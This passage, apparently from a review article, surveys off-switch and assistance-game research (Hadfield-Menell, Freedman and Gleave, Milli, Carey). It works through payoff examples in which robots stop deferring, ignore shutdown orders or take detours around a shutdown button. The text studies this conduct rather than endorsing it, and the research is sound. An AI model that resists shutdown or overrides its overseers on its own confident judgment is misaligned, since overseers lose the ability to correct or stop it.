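A robot might also try to influence the human's decision. In one version of the paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues planned to study this. They expected, but did not prove, that the link with the value of information would remove any incentive for the robot to mislead the human about her own preferences.

Hadfield-Menell later told Filan that assistance games were primarily an analytical tool. He did not think that building the AI systems of 2021 as solutions to such games would meaningfully reduce the risk of a global catastrophe. A system capable of causing such a catastrophe would need to keep track of its uncertainty far better than existing methods allowed. He thought the theory was mainly useful for showing which research was needed, above all on how to estimate uncertainty about what people value.

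Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their results complementary to those of Orseau and Armstrong, who ask when an agent can still learn the best policy despite being switched off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ask when the best policy lets a human switch the agent off. They assume that nobody can write down the correct reward function, and they treat a press of the off switch as evidence about what that function should be, whereas Orseau and Armstrong keep the press from affecting what the agent learns.

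A robot that treats interruptions as evidence of what people want could learn not to stack boxes against a fire exit, while a safely interruptible Q-learner would go back to stacking them after each interruption. But when people carry the warehouse robot in from the rain, the Q-learner correctly continues to value trips outside. Whether a robot that learns from interruptions can tell that people object to the rain and not to the trips depends on its model of why people press the switch.

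## When the human makes mistakes, the game repeats, or asking is costly

A rational human's decision is worth waiting for because she stops the robot only when its action would harm her. Real people also stop good actions and approve bad ones. In the earlier example, the robot believes that its action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth 7 and deferring to a rational human is worth 9. Now suppose that the human makes the wrong choice with probability ε, whatever the action is worth, and that the robot knows this. Deferring is then worth

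0.9 × (1 − ε) × 10 − 0.1 × ε × 20 = 9 − 11ε.

The robot defers only if its expected payoff from deferring is at least 7, so the human's error rate, ε, can be at most 2/11, or about 18%. If she errs one time in ten, the incentive to defer, Δ, is 0.9. If she errs one time in five, Δ is −0.2 and the robot bypasses her.

A more confident robot tolerates fewer human mistakes. If it is 99% sure that the action is worth +10, acting at once is worth 9.7 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.1ε, so the limit on ε falls to about 2%. For any beliefs about U, let G be the expected gain from good outcomes (9 in the original example) and L the expected loss from bad ones (2). The robot defers as long as ε ≤ min(G, L)/(G + L). This limit is highest, at 50%, when G and L are equal.

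These calculations assume that the robot is right about the probabilities, including how often the human errs. If it is, a robot that bypasses an error-prone human does what is best for her on average. In some of the results below, the robot that stops deferring serves the human better than it would by obeying her.

### Noisily rational humans

People are less likely to make a mistake when a lot is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with a noisily rational human, who lets the robot act with probability

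π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)).

The parameter β measures how error-prone the human is. She becomes rational as β approaches 0, and her decision approaches a coin toss as β grows. With β at 5, she approves an action worth +10 about 88% of the time and one worth −20 about 2% of the time. In the example, deferring to her is worth about 7.9, so the robot defers. It stops deferring once β passes about 7.5. At that point she wrongly stops the good action 21% of the time but wrongly approves the bad one only 6%.

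Theorem 2 gives Δ for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π′ is the slope of π, meaning how fast the chance of approval rises as the action becomes more valuable. C is the event that the human corrects the robot by overruling its best guess. If μ is positive, the robot's best guess is to act, so she corrects it by switching it off. If μ is negative, its best guess is to switch itself off, so she corrects it by letting it act.

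The proof starts from the value of deferring, E[π(U)U], and takes three steps:

1. For a normally distributed U and a smooth function f, E[U f(U)] = μE[f(U)] + σ²E[f′(U)]. Deferring is therefore worth μE[π(U)] + σ²E[π′(U)].
2. If μ is at least 0, the best alternative is to act at once, which is worth μ. Subtracting this leaves σ²E[π′(U)] − μ(1 − E[π(U)]), and 1 − E[π(U)] is the probability that the human switches the robot off.
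3. If μ is negative, the best alternative is to switch off, which is worth 0. Deferring is then better by σ²E[π′(U)] − |μ|E[π(U)], and E[π(U)] is the probability that she lets the robot act.

The term |μ| Pr(C) is what the robot would lose if corrections came at random. The other term is what it gains because corrections depend on U. The slope measures how strongly the human's decision depends on U, and the variance measures how uncertain the robot is about U. Their product equals the covariance between U and the probability of approval, and the formula holds for any distribution if the covariance replaces the product. In the +10/−20 example with a rational human, the formula gives 2.7 − 0.7 = 2. The robot also lost 0.7 by waiting when lightning, rather than a human, switched it off 10% of the time.

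The next table shows both terms for a robot with μ = 0.75 and σ = 1.

| Human | σ² E[π′(U)] | \|μ\| Pr(C) | Δ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| rational | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| β = 1 | 0.19 | 0.26 | −0.07 |
| coin toss | 0 | 0.375 | −0.375 |

As the human makes more mistakes, she corrects the robot more often and her corrections become less informative. The robot can still defer to her if it is uncertain enough. When σ is 2, it does defer to the human with β = 1, and Δ is about 0.29.

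For a noisily rational human, E[π′(U)] equals E[π(U)(1 − π(U))]/β. The numerator is small when her choices are predictable. If she almost always presses the switch, for example, pressing it gives the robot little information and therefore little reason to wait. If E[π′(U)] is negative, meaning that a human tends to stop the better actions, the robot never defers to her. If μ is 0, the second term vanishes, and the robot defers to any noisily rational human, however large β is.

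Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the opposite case with a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear, so σ is small and μ is positive. The toddler could hardly recognise a fault in the car's driving, let alone respond to one, so β is large. This makes Δ negative, and they consider it irresponsible to offer such a passenger an off switch. They add that the argument concerns the passenger's reasoning and would not apply to an adult with a physical disability.

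Most people would agree about the toddler, but the formula applies to adults too. If a robot keeps learning about U while the human's β stays the same, σ shrinks towards 0 and Δ tends to −|μ| times the chance that she errs at U = μ. Any fixed amount of human error therefore eventually makes the robot stop deferring.

### Dropping the normal distribution

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, considered a normal distribution and a smooth error curve unrealistic, though both make the algebra easy. They also objected that game theory requires rational players, which a noisily rational human is not. They used the Harsanyi transformation, a standard device in which an imaginary player called Nature makes random choices at the start of the game. Nature first chooses U and then the type of human. A rational human maximises her utility, while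 an "anti-rational" one minimises it. The robot knows the probabilities but not what Nature chose. Since the human has only two replies, a mistake always means choosing the worse one, so a mixture of the two types can represent any error rate.

The robot's best move then depends on five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if it is good, its average value if it is bad, and the probability that the human is rational in each case. The robot should act at once if the gains lost to wrong refusals would exceed the harm prevented by correct ones. The paper misprints this condition in a form that could never hold and makes a related error in its main theorem, though the theorem's proof has the right formula.

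A confident robot has reason to bypass the human only if she sometimes stops good actions. In the +10/−20 example, suppose she wrongly stops a fraction x of good actions and wrongly approves a fraction y of bad ones. The robot defers if 9x is at most 2(1 − y). If she catches every bad action, the robot still defers when she wrongly stops up to 22% of the good ones. If she never stops a good action, it defers however many bad ones she misses, because asking her can't make things worse.

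Most of the 2016 conclusions hold even if the robot's beliefs about U aren't normally distributed. The robot still never loses by deferring to a rational human, a robot that is certain about U still bypasses a human who makes mistakes, and the robot still weighs its own uncertainty against the human's mistakes. But greater variance no longer guarantees a stronger incentive to defer. A robot that thinks its action is worth either 5 or 15 is uncertain about U, but it will bypass any human who might wrongly refuse, because neither value is negative and there is no harm to prevent. A normal distribution always puts some probability below 0, so harm is always possible.

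Wängberg and colleagues' five numbers are enough only if the chance of a mistake does not depend on how good or bad the action is, though they claim the numbers are enough for any beliefs and any pattern of error. Suppose a good action is equally likely to be worth 1 or 19, and the human wrongly stops half of those worth 1 and none of those worth 19. She stops a quarter of all good actions, and good actions are worth 10 on average, so the formula gives a loss of 2.5 per good action. The real loss is 0.25, because every good action she stops is worth only 1. A noisily rational human is also more likely to make a mistake when less is at stake, so the formula overstates the loss from deferring to her.

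Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, object that it is artificial to model a human as minimising her own utility. This assumption is harmless in a single round with two replies, because the calculation uses only the probabilities of her replies. Their more substantial objection is that Wängberg and colleagues' robot never learns what the human wants. In Benavoli and colleagues' model, the human first compares pairs of options, such as risottos with different amounts of butter, and tells the robot which she prefers. The robot estimates her utility function from these answers, allowing for mistakes when two options are close in utility, and then decides whether to defer to her about a new recipe.

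Benavoli and colleagues again found that a robot defers to an error-prone human only if it is uncertain about her utility. They then ran 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy preferences. A robot that kept only the most probable utility function never deferred, and it never could, because it treated its estimate as certain. They compare this robot to an ordinary neural network that gives an estimate with no measure of its reliability, and advise against building assistants that way. Three methods that represented uncertainty more or less accurately led to similar decisions, so a rough estimate of uncertainty may be good enough.

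### A hundred rounds

The original game has no later rounds, so a robot that shuts down loses no future opportunities. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) extends the game to many rounds. In each round, the robot can act, propose an action, do nothing, or shut down. Shutting down ends the game. The human can tell the robot to shut down but cannot force it to. Both players try to maximize their total payoff over all rounds, with no discounting.

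In their example, the game lasts 100 rounds and the robot has two possible actions, a and b. Action a is worth −1 and b is worth 1, but the robot does not know this. It proposes a in the first round and the human tells it to shut down. The robot correctly concludes that a is not worth doing. In a one-round game it would switch itself off, but here it has 99 rounds left, and b might be good.

Suppose the robot thinks b is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1. If it stays on and proposes b, it has an even chance of earning 1 in every remaining round, for an expected total of 49.5. If the human refuses b as well, the robot gets 0, the same as if it had shut down. It therefore does nothing for the rest of the first round and proposes b in the second. As long as it has other actions left to propose, a robot that maximises expected utility will not shut down when told to.

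The human in this example is better off because the robot disobeyed. She would have liked it to do action b, but she could refuse action a only by telling the robot to shut down. Freedman and Gleave therefore add a third reply, "wait", which rejects the proposed action but lets the robot stay on. A rational human says "wait" if the robot could still do something useful and "off" only if it could not. The robot can now infer from "off" that none of its options is worth more than 0, so it has no reason to stay on.

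Freedman and Gleave relax their assumptions one at a time, so this repair assumes the human makes no mistakes. If "off" might be a mistake and there is no penalty for asking again, the robot can gain by staying on to check. When many rounds remain, even a small chance of a mistake makes checking worthwhile, because the robot loses nothing if the human confirms "off" and could gain a great deal if she retracts it. The human also has to know the value of everything the robot might still propose to tell whether "wait" or "off" is the right answer.

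### Longer plans

When a game has many rounds, the robot may propose a plan covering several of them, including how it will respond to later feedback. Freedman and Gleave argue that people find such plans much harder to judge than single actions. A human might, for example, mistakenly tell the robot to shut down in response to 10% of good plans. If these errors become more frequent as plans get longer, the robot will become more willing to ignore the human.

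In the +10/−20 example, the robot asks the human only if her chance of error is below 2/11, or about 18.2%. Suppose she judges each step of a plan correctly 98% of the time, and judges the whole plan correctly only if she gets every step right. For a ten-step plan, her chance of error is 1 − 0.98^10, or 18.3%, which is just above the limit. The robot would therefore propose a nine-step plan but carry out a ten-step one without asking.

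Freedman and Gleave warn designers against keeping the robot deferential by making it believe that the human is always rational. If she approved a plan with subtly harmful consequences, the robot would take her approval as proof that the consequences were good, and would go on to act on that belief.

They suggest limiting her to questions she can answer. She could approve only plans in which the robot asks about one small, simple action at a time. She can check that a plan has this form without working out its consequences. If she judges each small action correctly, the robot again has a reason to obey when she tells it to stop.

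A reader who commented on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* doubted that small actions are always easier to judge. An AI could ask permission to send each bit of a message over the internet, and the human would have no idea what the message would do. The person who replied agreed and added that nobody knows how to choose the right scale in general. "Make paperclips" seems like a natural single action to a person, but a designer could equally divide it into bending single pieces of wire, or treat building and running a factory as one action. Small steps therefore help only where a person can see the consequences of each one.

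### The cost of asking

Asking about every step also takes up the human's time and makes the robot wait. If each question reduces the payoff by c in the +10/−20 example, Δ becomes 2 − 11ε − c. The robot then asks only if c is no more than 2 with a rational human, or no more than 0.9 with a human who errs 10% of the time. Dividing a plan into small steps reduces ε but increases the number of questions, and so the total loss from asking.

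Freedman and Gleave imagine a household robot that asks whether it should shut off before every small action, such as picking up a mug or rinsing a plate. It would probably never do anything its owner objected to, but it would be practically useless. The best robot for the owner sometimes acts without asking but still shuts down when told to. In the off-switch game, acting without asking counts as bypassing the human, so Freedman and Gleave think the game's test for corrigibility does not quite match what people want from an assistant.

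If asking has no cost, a robot that is certain is indifferent between acting and deferring to a rational human. Even a tiny cost changes this. Benavoli and colleagues show that if deferring requires one more costly message, the robot never defers, even to a rational human. They conclude that people who value the off switch should not penalise the robot for sending messages. Without the penalty, the robot would have no incentive to avoid asking, but the human would still bear the cost of answering, and the robot would have no reason to spare her trivial questions.

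Asking is also sometimes not worthwhile because the human would not act on the question. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) models a warehouse robot that can either go ahead with a fast retrieval or ask its operator, at a cost of 100. The robot's sensors have detected a broken shelf bracket that the operator can't see. The robot estimates a 50% chance that its operator puts safety first. To such an operator, the retrieval is worth 430 on average if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is not.

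If such an operator treats a question as a warning, she will stop the robot. Asking is then worth 0.5 × 840 − 100 = 320, and the robot should ask whenever the chance that she is of this kind exceeds 100/840, or about 12%. If she instead relies on her prior belief that 30% of such retrievals are hazardous, she values the retrieval at 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and would let it go ahead even if the robot asked. The robot can predict this, so it saves the 100 by not asking, goes ahead with the retrieval and brings down the stack. The harm occurs because she does not take into account that the robot asks only when something is wrong, even though neither of them has a mistaken prior.

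In Tong's model, repetition can help oversight. The operator sees what happens after each retrieval, and if the accidents raise her estimate of the hazard above about 34%, she will step in when asked. She decides whether she is willing to intervene before she sees the robot's question, so the robot can also ask in one round to warn her for the next. Although more rounds weakened oversight in the 100-round game, Tong's partial analysis of repeated play shows that they do not always do so.

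### What a designer can fix

Freedman and Gleave accept that the proof is fragile, since small, realistic changes to the game overturn it, but they argue that the failures they found were mostly cautious. The robots typically paused, waited for more information or fell back on safer behaviour, and were unlikely to carry out the action the human had just refused. Many people on the forum where the post was published had concluded that assistance games do not produce corrigible agents. Freedman and Gleave suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree and finding out how much is enough to prevent a catastrophe. In the comments, one of the two added that strict corrigibility might be neither attainable nor desirable, and that no good theory yet combines it with the aim of being useful.

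The description fits the 100-round game well. The robot there stays on but does nothing harmful and asks before trying anything else. The description fits the other two cases less well, because a robot that thinks the human makes too many mistakes, or that asking her is too much trouble, goes ahead with an action she might have stopped. The commenter who raised the problem of small actions also doubted that assistance games in general count as nearly corrigible. The reply was that the post made this claim only for some of the behaviours it described.

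Designers can remove the failure in the 100-round game fairly easily by giving people a way to refuse an action without shutting the robot down. They can make mistakes rarer by having the robot explain its plans clearly and divide them into steps that a person can judge. They can reduce the burden of asking by having the robot ask only about uncertain or dangerous actions. If an operator ignores warnings, designers can teach her that the robot asks only when it has found a problem.

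Designers can't eliminate human error or the cost of asking, and as a robot learns, smaller amounts of either are enough to make it stop deferring. In the +10/−20 example, raising the robot's confidence from 90% to 99% cuts the error rate it will tolerate from 18% to 2%, and the highest cost at which it will ask a rational human from 2 to 0.2. Making the robot less confident than the evidence justifies would restore deference but reduce its value to the human. As long as the robot's model is correct, the human loses nothing on average when it stops deferring, because it does so only when asking would lose more value than it saves.

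## When the robot's model of human preferences is wrong

A robot that bypasses an error-prone human serves her well only if its own beliefs are right. If its prior or reward function is wrong, it can reason correctly from false beliefs and bypass a human it should have obeyed. This is the most serious objection to the approach, because people most need an off switch when something in the robot has gone wrong.

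### When disobedience pays

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a robot that receives a long series of orders. In each round it can choose between several actions, each described by a list of numbers called features. For a delivery route, the features might be its length and how much noise the robot makes along it. The human's reward is a weighted sum of the features, and only she knows the weights. She orders an action, usually but not always the best one, and the robot decides whether to carry it out. One round affects later rounds only through what the robot learns about her weights.

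A robot that obeys every order repeats all of the human's mistakes. A robot can instead estimate her preference weights from all her orders so far and choose the best action by that estimate. This can work better than obeying her because one mistaken order counts for little among many good ones. Milli and colleagues proved that, if the robot's model is right, a robot that acts on the mean of its posterior over the weights never does worse in expectation than an obedient one. It follows every order only if the human is rational. Otherwise, it becomes less obedient as it learns, until it follows only the orders that are best. A human who makes more mistakes gains more from such a robot in the long run, but she has to wait longer because her orders reveal less about what she wants.

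### Missing and superfluous features

Milli and colleagues then ran simulations in which the robot had the wrong list of features. When the list included irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more often than it would have with the right list. It still reached the maximum gain, because it could learn that the extra features had no weight. When features were missing, the robot obeyed less often than it should have, and the human was sometimes worse off than with a blindly obedient robot.

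Suppose the delivery robot knows only the length of each route, while its owner also wants quiet in the evenings. She sometimes orders the short route and sometimes the long one. The robot can't see the pattern, so it attributes the difference to her mistakes and starts to overrule her. If its model had included noise, it could have explained both kinds of order. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to include too many features rather than too few.

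"Should Robots Be Obedient?" also found that a simpler robot is more robust than the ideal one. The simpler robot uses maximum likelihood. It ignores any prior and picks the weights that make the human's orders most probable. It chooses the same actions even if it is wrong about β, which measures how error-prone she is. In the noisily rational model, her orders depend only on the weights divided by β, so a wrong β multiplies all the estimated weights by the same factor and leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. The ideal robot lacks this protection because β determines how far her orders outweigh its prior. The maximum-likelihood robot also obeys her first order whenever any set of weights could make that order the best one.

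Milli and colleagues gave the robot a way to test its model of human preferences. The robot obeys every order during a trial period. For each order, it estimates the weights of the features in its model from that order alone, then checks whether those weights would have led it to choose the same action. If the model has the right features, they almost always would. If the check fails too often, the robot concludes that its model is wrong and stays obedient permanently. In simulations with a trial period of ten orders, this robot did better than a robot that skipped the test when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

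The test works best on models that are far too simple. Suppose there are ten actions and the robot knows only one feature. Only the actions with the most and the least of that feature can ever be best, so an order for any of the other eight shows that the model is missing a feature. If the robot knows nine features out of ten, some set of weights almost always makes any given action the best. The robot can then explain each individual order, so the test will not reveal the missing tenth feature.

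### A sign error

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) considers a robot whose reward function contains a programming error. In the paper's basic game, the robot can take a safe path, worth 1 to the human, or a risky path, worth 2 − 52θ. Only the human knows θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky path is worth either 2 or −50. The designers give the robot the formula and leave it to learn θ from the human's orders, which it assumes are right more than 99% of the time. But in 10% of cases the designers get a sign wrong and give the robot the formula 2 + 52θ, an error that the robot's model does not allow for.

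The faulty formula gives the risky path a value of 2 or 54, which is higher than the safe path's value in either case. The faulty robot therefore takes the risky path whatever the human orders, and its uncertainty about θ doesn't affect its choice.

In 5% of games the robot is faulty and θ is 1, so the human loses 50. This contributes −2.5 to her expected payoff. In the other 95% she can gain at most 2, which contributes at most 1.9, so her expected payoff is negative whatever orders she gives. The best she can do is to order the path that is really better. A working robot obeys, and her expected payoff is

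0.45 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05.

Carey next puts a shutdown button partway along the risky path, with shutdown worth 0. If the robot can choose whether to obey the button, adding it changes nothing, because the faulty robot expects at least 2 from carrying on. The off-switch theorem guarantees a positive incentive to defer only if the robot thinks its action could be harmful. The faulty robot rules this out, so it can only interpret a shutdown order as a mistake.

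A hard override, which shuts the robot down whatever it has concluded, solves the problem. The human can always order the safe path and press the button if the robot takes the risky one anyway. She gets 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, for an expected payoff of 0.9. If she instead uses what she knows about θ and allows the risky path when it is worth 2, her expected payoff rises to 1.45, which is 2.5 more than without the override.

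This gain disappears if the robot can reach the same destination by a detour that avoids the button. The faulty robot takes the detour even though it is no shorter and earns no more reward. It does so because its model includes a small chance that people press buttons by mistake, and its formula counts any press on the path with the button as a mistake.

### Two failed repairs

The designers could reward the robot for shutting down. Carey tries a bonus of 100, while shutdown is still worth 0 to the human. The faulty robot now goes to the button and shuts down, but so does the working robot, and the human gets nothing from either.

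A smaller bonus would not help, because any bonus large enough to stop the faulty robot would also stop the working one. The faulty robot thinks the risky path is best for both values of θ, so it learns nothing about θ from her orders. It expects (2 + 54)/2 = 28 from the risky path and will ignore any bonus below 28. The working robot can never earn more than 2 by doing its job, so any bonus above 2 is enough to make it shut down.

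Utility indifference replaces the fixed bonus with one equal to the payoff the robot would expect if it carried on. In Carey's version, the designers calculate this amount from the moment the robot reaches the button. Whether this works depends on how the detour affects the robot's payoff. If the detour lowers it by 0.01, the faulty robot goes past the button, the human shuts it down, and her expected payoff is again 0.9. If the detour raises it by 0.01, for instance because the robot can reuse the button's parts, the robot takes the detour and the loss of 50 recurs.

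| Game | Faulty robot when θ = 1 | Human's expected payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No button | takes the risky path | −1.05 at best |
| Button the robot may ignore | ignores it | −1.05 at best |
| Hard override | shuts down | 0.9 or more |
| Hard override with a free detour | takes the detour | −1.05 at best |
| The same with a bonus of 100 | shuts down, like the working robot | 0 |
| Indifference, detour costs 0.01 | shuts down | 0.9 |
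| Indifference, detour gains 0.01 | takes the detour | −1.05 at best |

Carey also considers a reward for shutting down that matches whatever the robot could get by avoiding shutdown, including by the detour. The robot is then indifferent, so the theory no longer determines what it will do. The designers could add a rule that it defers to the human whenever it is indifferent. But it would be indifferent wherever its actions could affect the chance of shutdown, so it would have to defer in all those situations, and there would be little point in giving it any autonomy.

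Together, the games violate all four conditions that Soares and colleagues set for a shutdown button. The faulty robot ignores the button in one game and avoids it in others, and in the bonus game even the working robot shuts itself down. The detour can also represent a robot that removes the parts needed for shutdown or builds a successor without them, which violates the condition on successors.

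### A wrong prior

A robot can also have the right reward function but the wrong probabilities. In the +10/−20 example, suppose the robot assigns the bad outcome a prior probability of 1% when the true probability is 10%. It will then defer to the human only if the human's error rate is below about 2%, instead of 18%.

Suppose the human makes a mistake 5% of the time. The robot calculates that acting at once is worth 9.7 and deferring about 9.4, so it acts. Acting is actually worth 7, while deferring would be worth 9 − 11 × 0.05 = 8.45. The human loses 1.45 on average because the robot is overconfident. A robot with good evidence that the bad outcome had a probability of 1% would make the same calculation and be right to act, so the calculation alone can't show whether a robot is overconfident.

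A sign error has a stronger effect. If the robot has the right probabilities but counts the bad outcome as +20 instead of −20, it expects a payoff of 11 from acting and treats no outcome as harmful. It will bypass anyone who might wrongly stop it, even if they would rarely do so.

Evidence can often correct a wrong prior, but not a sign error like this one. Suppose the human can object to the action before the robot decides, and the robot knows her error rate is 5%. She is 19 times as likely to object to a bad action as to a good one. After one objection, the robot with the wrong prior raises its probability of the bad outcome from 1% to 16%, but it still expects to gain about 5.2, so it goes ahead. With the right prior, the probability would have risen from 10% to 68%, and the robot would have stopped. A second, independent objection would raise the probability to 78% for the robot with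 the wrong prior, and it would stop too.

The robot with the sign error would carry on no matter how many times the human objected. Its model predicts that a sensible human would approve both outcomes, so it treats each objection as one of the mistakes she makes 5% of the time and learns nothing from it. Objections also can't correct a prior that gives the bad outcome a probability of exactly zero, because no evidence can raise that probability. Carey notes that errors in the prior or in the discount rate can cause failures like those in his games.

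### A wrong model of how people choose

A robot that learns from people also needs a model of how their behaviour reflects what they want. In an assistance game, the human has a reason to teach the robot, but real people may not do so. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) asked whether it is safer for the robot to assume that people are teaching it or that they are not.

In one example, a robot watches someone walk and tries to infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. A literal human walks to her destination and, if grass is allowed, is equally likely to use the grass or the pavement. A pedagogic human always walks on the grass if it is allowed, to show the robot that it is. Suppose the robot starts with even odds and sees her take the pavement. It lowers the probability that grass is allowed to 1/3 if it assumes she is literal, but concludes that grass is forbidden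 if it assumes she is pedagogic. The second conclusion is too strong if she is actually literal.

Milli and Dragan proved that it is worse to mistake a literal human for a teacher than to mistake a teacher for a literal human. The proof holds for any game in which both players receive the same payoff:

1. A teacher does at least as well with a literal-minded robot as a literal human does, because she adapts her behaviour to that robot.
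2. A literal human does at least as well with a literal-minded robot as with any other, because that robot's behaviour is the best response to hers.
3. A teacher with a literal-minded robot therefore does at least as well as a literal human with a robot that expects teaching.

They then tested both robots on data from 60 people who had moved through a grid with tiles of three colours, where each colour could be safe or dangerous. Some knew that a learner would see their path and that they would earn a bonus based on the learner's score. Each robot had to identify the right reward function out of eight. The literal-minded robot did better with people who weren't teaching, as the theorem predicts. It also did slightly better with people who were trying to teach, but the difference was not statistically significant.

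Milli and Dragan suspected that people vary in how much they teach, but letting the robot estimate this for each person made no difference. They also showed that a model that predicts people's behaviour more accurately can make the robot worse at inferring what those people want. This is a problem for anyone who judges the robot's model by how well it predicts behaviour.

Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, argue for robots that do expect teaching. In their example, a human and a robot are building one of two shapes out of four blocks. Two blocks are already in place, one on top of the other. The first shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, and the second needs one at the side and one on top. The human places a block, and then the robot places the last one. If b is the robot's prior probability for the first shape, a literal-minded robot that sees her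 place a block at the side raises it to

2b / (1 + b).

The factor of 2 is there because a literal human always plays at the side for the first shape, but only half the time for the second. If b is below 1/3, the result is still below 1/2, so the robot puts the last block on top and builds the second shape. If a human who wants the first shape puts her own block on top instead, she spoils it. She therefore can't get the first shape, even though it is on the robot's list of possible goals and she makes no mistakes.

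Lazarski and Fisac's robot assumes that the human chose her move by considering how a literal-minded robot would react. It therefore takes a block at the side as a signal for the first shape and a block on top as a signal for the second. As the human becomes perfectly rational, the robot becomes certain of the right shape, as long as its prior did not rule that shape out. The method applies only if every goal has its own signal and signalling carries no penalty for the human.

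The repair also works only if people use the signals. Suppose b is 1/4 and accurate, and each correctly placed block scores 1 and each misplaced block scores −1. The new robot always scores 2 with a human who signals, but averages 1.25 with a literal human, because half of those who want the second shape happen to play at the side and get the first. The literal-minded robot averages 1.5 with the same people. Lazarski and Fisac reply that their robot gives people more control over the outcome whether or not its model is accurate. The robot does respond more to what people do, but in this example it also treats some moves as signals when people didn't intend them that way.

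Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) assume no prior over preferences in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*. A human and an assistant play the same game many times, and the human's preferences may change from round to round. Over time, their average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. The researchers also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction, under a standard assumption in complexity theory. But the assistant has to observe the true reward after every round, which the robot in the off-switch game cannot do. An error in the reward signal would mislead this assistant too.

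### Noticing that the model is wrong

Carey constructed a case in which a robot passes Milli and colleagues' test but still acts on a false model. In each round, the human can order a better or a worse action, and she always orders the better one. Because of a programming error, the robot treats the two as a single action and performs the worse version whenever it chooses that action. During the trial period, it predicts all her orders correctly, so it concludes that its model is sound. It then chooses for itself and performs the worse action in every round, so the total loss grows without limit. If the better action is shutting down, the robot will ignore every order to shut down while believing that it is obeying her.

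Experiments with robot arms show a milder form of the same problem. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, describe a person who pushes an arm away because it is too close to her. The robot's list of possible preferences includes the arm's distance from the table but not its distance from people. The push also changes the arm's distance from the table, so the robot wrongly learns to move closer to it. Bobu and colleagues had the robot estimate how relevant each push was to the preferences it could represent and learn less from pushes that seemed irrelevant. In a user study, this reduced unintended learning.

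*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) applies the idea to demonstrations as well as pushes. The researchers acknowledge that a robot with the wrong set of hypotheses can still explain people's behaviour fairly well, and so mistake the error for slight noise. Their method also can't tell whether the fault lies in the list of preferences or in the model of how people act. The method therefore helps when people do something the robot finds hard to explain, which never happens with Carey's robot.

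### Would more hypotheses help?

Defenders of assistance games reply that any method can fail if someone implements it wrongly. Hadfield-Menell and his three colleagues, who originated the theory, had already listed the issue as future work, and he and two of them then worked with Milli on the 2017 study.

An off switch is supposed to work when other parts of the machine have failed. In an assistance game, the robot uses the same prior and reward function to decide what to do and whether to defer. One error can therefore make the robot both dangerous and likely to ignore the switch. In the versions of the game that Freedman and Gleave examined, the failures were mostly cautious, but Carey's faulty robot goes ahead with the action the human is trying to stop.

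A better reply is that the robot should consider more possibilities, as Milli and colleagues advised. This would work in Carey's game. Suppose the faulty robot sees a 1% chance that its formula has the wrong sign, and therefore a 0.5% chance that the risky path is worth −50. Suppose it also expects the human to choose her order at random 1% of the time, from three possible orders at the button. It then considers an order to shut down almost certain if the path is harmful and about 0.3% likely if it is not. If it receives that order, it puts the chance of harm at about 60% and expects to lose about 19 by carrying on, so it shuts down. It also has no reason to take a detour, even one without a penalty, because it expects the button to prevent more loss than mistaken presses would cause.

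This robot obeys because someone thought of sign errors and included them in its hypotheses. Carey argues that, to be corrigible in general, a robot would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter. Reasoning about all possible worlds and values is far beyond any computer, so designers have to use approximations. These would have to be free of bugs and let the robot learn whatever turned out to matter in every future situation where its values might be wrong. Carey concludes that the off-switch theorems are no substitute for a working shutdown button.

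*The Specification Trap* (2025) takes the objection further. It grants that assistance games improve on learning a fixed reward function. But the robot is uncertain only about which utility function a person has, and assumes that a utility function is the right way to represent what people value. If that assumption is false, adding more utility functions to the robot's list would not correct it. The argument identifies a possible error that the robot's uncertainty can't cover, though it doesn't show that the assumption leads to harmful behaviour in practice.

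### A small module that designers can verify

Carey accepts that some part of the system has to work if the button is to work. He wants that part to be as small as possible, so that programmers could check its code rigorously, ideally by formal proof. He asks for a system that learns human values and meets three requirements:

1. A small, verified module watches for shutdown commands and can override the system's actions.
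2. The system has no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module.
3. The system has some small incentive to keep the module.

All three requirements should hold even if the reward function, the prior, the available actions and other parts contain serious errors. The hard override in Carey's game meets the first requirement but fails the second once there is a detour. A robot that is exactly indifferent to shutdown would meet the second but not the third. In the off-switch game with a rational human, the robot has the incentives that the second and third requirements describe only if its prior and reward function are close enough to the truth.

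MIRI concluded in *New paper*, its announcement of Carey's result, that even a system that learns its utility function needs additional lines of defence. Carey thought it quite feasible to describe a system that met his requirements within the assistance-game framework. He did not construct one, and his games show why the second requirement is difficult. Programmers can verify the code of a small module, but whether the robot will avoid that module depends on the rest of the robot's beliefs and objectives.

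## When the human's decision tells the robot too little

A faulty reward function or a wrong prior can make a robot ignore an order it should have obeyed. But a robot can also have reason to bypass a human when nobody has made a programming error. The robot gains from deferring only if the human's decision gives it information it lacks. The decision may give it too little if the robot expects to learn what she wants without it, knows things about the situation that she doesn't, or doubts that her decision reflects her preferences.

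### Fully updated deference

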